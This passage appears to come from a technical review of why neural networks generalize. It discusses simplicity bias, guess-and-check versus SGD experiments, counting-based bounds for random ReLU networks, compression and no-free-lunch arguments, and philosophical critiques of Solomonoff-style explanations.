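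Networks of ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, brought complexity close to the minimum for every type of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Width had no effect on complexity, but multiplying internal signals together raised it, even in ReLU networks.

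Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, it produced something like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network but could not make up for the missing bias, and the trained network was practically useless on new data.

These results are good evidence that the bias comes from the architecture, but they pose a problem for the argument from Levin's theorem. A short program can describe a sine network as easily as a ReLU network, so the simplicity of the parameter-function map does not explain why ReLU networks favour simple functions and sine networks don't. Teney and colleagues' explanation is partly that engineers kept the components that worked, and these happen to favour a level of complexity that often suits real data. They add that matching the complexity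 of the target is not enough, because two architectures with equal complexity scores can produce visibly different patterns.

### Guess and check on sixteen images

In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on training sets small enough for randomly drawn weights to fit. They reported that it generalized about as well as SGD, and that it did better with wider networks. They argued from this that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's own bias is secondary. The group of Micah Goldblum, a co-author, had also found that language models with random weights prefer low-complexity sequences.

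A year later, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near tie to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. With starting weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check did not change.

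Large starting weights can make SGD stall early. They produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first gets every label right. The gradients then almost vanish, leaving some images only just on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. Guess and check avoids this problem because multiplying all the weights in a layer of such a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change its answers. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them.

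Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Extra width helped SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Extra depth hurt guess and check, and SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had seen guess and check improve with width because they compared networks with similar values of a normalized loss. Peleg and Hein show that a different normalization reverses the trend, and they rely on test accuracy instead.

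The architecture still accounts for most of the improvement over chance on this task, so this result does not refute the architectural view. Random guessing scores 50%, guess and check scores 83%, and SGD scores 96%. The optimizer therefore removes about three quarters of the errors that remain after the architecture's contribution. Whether that effect is secondary depends on the question being asked, but it matters to anyone who wants a usable classifier. The experiments also stop at about 32 training images, because guess and check would take too much computation with more. Peleg and Hein suspect that depth would help with more data.

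*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about a simpler problem, recovering a low-rank matrix (one with a lot of repeated structure) from a limited number of measurements. The learner represents its guess as a product of several matrices, which makes it a simplified neural network. For linear, tanh and other antisymmetric units, the paper proves that guess and check gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to succeed on problems of this kind, so the optimizer is essential here.

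In a very wide linear network, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent noise. Measuring some combinations of them therefore gives no information about the others. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check approaches perfect generalization as depth increases, for linear units and suitably normalized Gaussian weights. Whether networks need gradient descent to generalize can therefore depend on their width and depth, even within one simple family.

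### A theorem about random ReLU networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Their learner picks uniformly among all weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a small tolerance. Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, and that a smaller network of width w and depth d would be enough to explain the data. With n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about

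wdWD / n

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Here a wrong prediction is one that misses the true value by more than the tolerance.

The proof depends on counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Let w units in each layer reproduce the small network, with any spare layers passing the result along. Weights into these units from the other units must be zero. Weights into the other units can then take any value, because those units don't affect the output. Each layer has about W² weights, but only about wW of them lead into the w units, so about wWD weights are constrained in total.

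Suppose each weight has q possible values. Then at least a fraction q^(-wWD) of all settings computes the right function. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1-ε)^n, or roughly e^(-εn). Once εn is well above wWD ln q, the good settings that fit the data greatly outnumber the bad ones, so a setting chosen at random from those that fit the data almost certainly has an error below ε.

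Buzaglo and colleagues introduced this kind of argument in 2024 for weights limited to a fixed list of values. The argument fails for continuous weights, because a setting with some weights exactly zero has no volume. Madhow and Wang instead let each constrained weight vary within a small interval and show that the network still computes nearly the same function. Small errors can grow exponentially as they pass through the layers, so the interval may have to shrink exponentially with d. Taking the logarithm turns this into the extra factor of d in the rate.

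For example, if a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has around 10 million weights. The bound is a big improvement on one that grows with the number of weights, but it is still vacuous until there are well over 300,000 examples, and the ignored factors raise that number further.

Madhow and Wang also allow for m corrupted labels, which the learner must fit along with the correct ones. Their proof adds units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted point and leave the function unchanged elsewhere. The rate becomes W(wD + m)d / n. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the bound levels off at about W times that share. At a width of 1,000, it therefore guarantees nothing unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

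This result measures a function's simplicity by the size of the smallest ReLU network that computes it, not by Kolmogorov complexity, so it doesn't require choosing a universal computer or using Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in. The counting argument also guarantees that simple functions take up at least a certain amount of the space of weights, which the simplicity-bias bound does not. However, network size is a narrower measure of simplicity, so the theorem guarantees little for a function that has a short program but needs a large network, such as one that repeats a step many times.

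The result does not conflict with Alexander and colleagues' theorem on width, which does not cover ReLU units. Madhow and Wang's bound also gets worse as W grows, though only in proportion to W. The result does not settle the dispute over SGD either. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their sampler is infeasible to run, and they study it because it leaves the optimizer out. Their proofs are compatible with an optimizer that favours unusually good or unusually bad solutions within the fitting region.

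## No free lunch, compression bounds and Wilson's account

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive a guarantee of good generalization from simplicity without claiming anything about what networks with random weights compute. They agree with the Oxford group that networks favour simple functions and that real data are simple. They dispute a common reading of the no free lunch theorems.

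### Wolpert's theorem and the usual inference

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible labelling counts equally. With two classes, the average is 50%, because under this assumption the training labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Goldblum and colleagues show how strong the assumption is with the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all binary sequences are equally likely, the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

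By the theorem, a learner that does well on some problems must do badly on others, but the theorem doesn't specify which others, and they may never come up in practice. It therefore doesn't establish what many researchers have inferred from it, that every problem needs its own specialized learner. A second no free lunch theorem, which involves no averaging, has the same limitation. It shows that for every learner there is some task on which that learner probably does badly and another does perfectly, but this task may never come up in practice either.

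Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all the labellings in a uniform average are incompressible, while real data are compressible. They used bzip2, a standard compression tool, to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. The same data compressed only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled it, so much of the saving came from structure in the text. But the labels matter more than the inputs for learning, and compressing labels requires a classifier.

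### A no free lunch theorem about compression

A classifier that gives each label a probability can also compress the labels. Arithmetic coding stores a label of probability p in about -log2 p bits, so labels that the classifier confidently predicts take up little space. Anyone with the inputs, the classifier and the compressed labels can recover all the original labels. Random labels from C classes almost certainly need about log2 C bits each, so a classifier cannot save more bits on them than its own description takes up.

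The theorem makes this exact. For n examples with uniformly random labels, with probability at least 1 - δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C - (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average of -ln of the probability that p gives to the correct label. Guessing uniformly among C classes gives a cross-entropy of ln C, and c is a constant. Ignoring c, with two classes, 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit classifier can save at most about 1,027 of the 60,000 bits needed to encode the labels under uniform guessing.

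Networks that memorize random labels do not contradict this theorem, but their descriptions must be about as long as the labels. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which is about unseen examples, this one limits how well a classifier can fit the labels of a given dataset.

On real data, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried. The total size, including the networks and the decoding program, was well below that of random labels.

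### A prior that the analyst chooses

To reach unseen examples, Goldblum and colleagues use the finite-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every function h a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 - δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where the true error is the expected error on new examples from the same source.

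The proof starts with one function h, fixed in advance. The chance that its training error is below its true error by more than t is at most e^(-2nt²). The analyst chooses t separately for each function so that this bound equals P(h)δ. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any function's training error is too low by more than its t is at most δ. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function training selects, whatever the training method.

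Goldblum and colleagues choose the prior 2^(-K(h)), using the prefix version of K so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then K(h) ln 2. With 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, the gap is at most 24 percentage points for a 10,000-bit hypothesis and at most 7.6 for a 1,000-bit one. Above roughly 173,000 bits (22 kilobytes), the limit exceeds 100 points and the bound is vacuous. Nobody can calculate K(h) exactly, but the size of a compressed file plus its decoder is an upper limit on it, and overestimating K(h) only loosens the bound.

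The same formula weakens the case for having specialists choose a learner by hand. If a program compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best, an equal prior of 10^(-8) on each model limits the gap between validation error and expected error on new data to 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence (the paper states a looser 3.4). An algorithm can therefore choose the model with little risk of overfitting.

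In the Oxford group's argument, P(f) is a property of the network that depends on its architecture and the distribution of its weights. In Wilson's argument, the analyst chooses the prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that this prior need not match the network's, and that a poor match only loosens the generalization bound. Wilson's argument therefore makes no claim about which functions random weights produce, so it does not need Levin's theorem and is unaffected by the simplicity-bias bound being one-sided.

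However, the bound certifies a compressible solution only after training has found one. It does not explain why training finds such a solution, which is what the Oxford argument was meant to explain.

The bound does not favour simplicity either. An analyst could give half the prior to a single function a million bits long, and the bound would limit that function's gap to 0.7 points. The function would almost certainly fit the training data badly, but the guarantee would be valid. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, an online note, makes a similar point about rules with prime serial numbers. Most of these rules are long programs, yet a bound holds because there are few of them, and a random set of the same density would work as well. A prior that favours short programs gives useful guarantees only if short programs fit real data.

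### Tables, number sequences and untrained networks

Goldblum and colleagues tested the bound on tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and flight delays. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel per feature, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. The images lack the spatial structure that convolutional networks exploit, but the networks still predicted well, and the bounds were close to their test errors. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of this performance.

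Their appendix weakens this conclusion because it shows that they trained the certified networks to be compressible. Training could adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers, each of which moved the weights along a fixed random direction. A further stage rounded these numbers to a small set of values. The experiment supports the claim about real data by showing that short rules predict these labels well, but it cannot show that ordinary training tends to find short rules. Wilson replies that restricted networks often perform nearly as well as unrestricted ones, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights do not rely on this kind of compression. The first point shows only that compressible solutions are good enough, not that unrestricted training finds them.

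The bound also depends on whether the code for the architecture and decoder is counted. In the label-compression experiments, that code took about 2.5 kilobytes, which at 60,000 examples would by itself allow a generalization gap of 34 percentage points. Wilson leaves the architecture out of the count by measuring K(h|A), the length of the shortest program for h when the architecture A is already available. This is legitimate if the analyst fixes A before seeing the data, but it means that how simple h is depends on the architecture.

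In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by small formulas. The formulas combined addition, multiplication and integer division with the number 2 and the position i, so (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with complexity, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had already trained on a huge amount of text, so the result does not distinguish a preference learned in training from one due to the architecture.

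Untrained GPT-2 models avoid that problem, but their outputs were scored with a much cruder measure of complexity, the length of the shortest pattern that produces the sequence by repetition. By this measure, 0101010101 has complexity 2, while nine 0s followed by a 1 has the maximum complexity of 10, although a short program can print it. Randomly initialized models produced low-complexity sequences of ten bits more often. For sequences of 100 bits, however, the average complexity was 98.00, compared with 98.36 for coin tosses. This difference is tiny, though statistically clear with 100,000 samples of each. Training lowered the average to between 46 and 61, depending on the size of the model. This is evidence of a slight initial bias toward repetition, and most of the bias in the trained models came from training.

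### Soft inductive biases

Wilson builds these ideas into a general account of generalization. A hard restriction rules out some functions entirely, as when an engineer limits a model to straight lines. A soft inductive bias keeps every function available but favors some over others that fit the data equally well.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms, Σ w_j x^j, trained with a penalty of Σ γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. The penalty therefore favors a line when the data lie on one, but the model uses higher powers when the data are complicated, and with 150 of them it can fit pure noise.

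Goldblum and colleagues did something similar with two image classifiers, the small GoogLeNet and a large transformer. They averaged the two models' outputs, with a penalty on the transformer's share. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, where the transformer alone scored 72.0%, and 81.1% on the much larger ImageNet, where GoogLeNet alone scored 69.8%. But on CIFAR-100 it scored about three points below GoogLeNet.

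Wilson argues that other models share three supposedly mysterious features of deep learning:

- **Benign overfitting** means that a model can fit noise perfectly but still predict well on structured data. The polynomial does this, and so does a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered.
- **Overparameterization** is also normal for Gaussian processes, many of which amount to models with infinitely many parameters.
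- **Double descent** means that error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. It occurs in linear models, and physicists described it in 1989.

Wilson considers other features more distinctive of neural networks. They learn their own measure of which inputs are similar, and low-error paths connect separately trained networks. Large transformers can also learn very different tasks from examples in their input, without changing their weights.

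The comparison is a convincing argument against the claim that these phenomena require a new theory of generalization. It explains less about where a network's preference comes from, since nobody wrote a penalty for the network by hand, as someone did for the polynomial. Wilson suggests that simple, flat solutions take up a larger share of weight space in larger networks, and he calls the reason for the stronger bias in larger models an open question. He also gives the optimizer a minor role, partly because of guess-and-check results that Peleg and Hein later weakened.

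Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, a limitation that Finzi, Wilson and several co-authors have since addressed in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low complexity, but a learner with limited computation cannot predict it. Low complexity therefore does not guarantee that a network can learn from the data. The paper's new measure, epiplexity, counts only the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract.

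### Sterkenburg's objection

Goldblum et al. and Wilson both refer to Solomonoff induction as an ideal. It predicts a sequence by weighting every program that could have produced it by 2^(-L), where L is the program's length, and it eventually predicts any computable pattern correctly. The Oxford group notes that networks with a simplicity bias resemble Solomonoff induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the comparison explains very little.

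His first point is that no usable learner can learn every sequence a program can generate, which is the property that makes the ideal attractive. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Every real learner therefore fails on some computable sequences, however closely it imitates the ideal.

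He also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's ideal method works. The method succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. Mathematicians can define the same predictors in other ways, some of which don't obviously involve short programs.

The most damaging point for explanations of deep learning is that probabilities and description lengths are interchangeable. For any computable prior, one can construct a language in which probable functions have short descriptions, as the proof of the simplicity-bias bound does. Every computable learner therefore favours simplicity in some language, much as it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method on some universal computer. Calling a network's prior a proxy for the universal prior does not distinguish it from the prior of a network that generalizes badly.

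Wilson argues that the choice of programming language makes little difference because a translator between two languages typically takes at most kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But the bound depends on the length of the hypothesis. Adding a one-kilobyte translator lengthens the hypothesis by 8,000 bits, enough to raise the limit in the earlier example from 7.6 points to about 23. The effect shrinks with far more data, but it is significant at the scale of many of the experiments.

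Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives a qualified defence of simplicity. He writes that the match between networks and a common compression algorithm "can only be a starting point". Researchers should then find out which kinds of data the simplicity bias suits.

### The reply from Oxford

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, anticipate much of this. They respond to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who argued that an algorithm restricted to a limited number of the most complex hypotheses would learn as well as one restricted to the same number of simple ones. They agree with him that learning theory does not show simple hypotheses to be more credible, but they defend simplicity on practical grounds.

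A learner has to limit the hypotheses it considers without knowing in advance which one is right. It can start at the lowest complexity and raise the limit until it includes the target. Relatively few hypotheses lie below any given limit. Herrmann's alternative has no such starting point, because there is no most complex hypothesis if descriptions can be arbitrarily long.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis also accept that simplicity depends on the language, but argue that learnability does too. For some logical rules, finding a formula that fits the data is computationally intractable in one standard form and feasible in another. They hold that a network needs its simplicity bias to do well on structured data, and that the remaining question is "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

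This answers the charge that a preference for simplicity is useless, but not the charge that the word "universal" adds nothing. The better defence of the Oxford work is that its researchers did not design Lempel-Ziv complexity to match neural networks. A match with an existing measure is a real finding, whereas one can always construct a language afterwards to suit a given learner. The match also helps to predict which Boolean functions a network will learn. This defence does not use Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg wonders whether the references to it are only "decorative prose", a term Keinath-Esmail and Louis use for passages that scientists add for rhetorical effect.

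### When simple features mislead

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, take up the question of which data the bias suits. They treat a learner as a compressor that minimizes the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples. A complex rule therefore overtakes a simple one at

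N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example)

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

They tested this on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into small and large numbers. Shape was the reliable clue, but the digits also had colours that tended to go with one answer, and in some experiments the images carried watermarks from a bank of random patterns. With little data, the networks relied on colour, which is simple but fails when the colours change. With more data, they switched to shape. When the watermarks were highly predictive, still more data made the networks switch from shape to memorizing the watermarks, which would be useless in a new setting. A preference for simple rules therefore did harm by favouring colour over shape, but it also helped by discouraging the networks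 from memorizing watermarks.

Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. However, Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule from how quickly a network learned it when only one clue was informative. The result shows that how quickly a network learns each clue separately predicts which one it uses when both are available. It provides little evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, and the clues in real images can rarely be separated so cleanly.

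The finite-hypothesis bound does not rule out such shortcuts, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A short rule that relies on colour can have a low training error and a tight guarantee, and still fail when the colours change.
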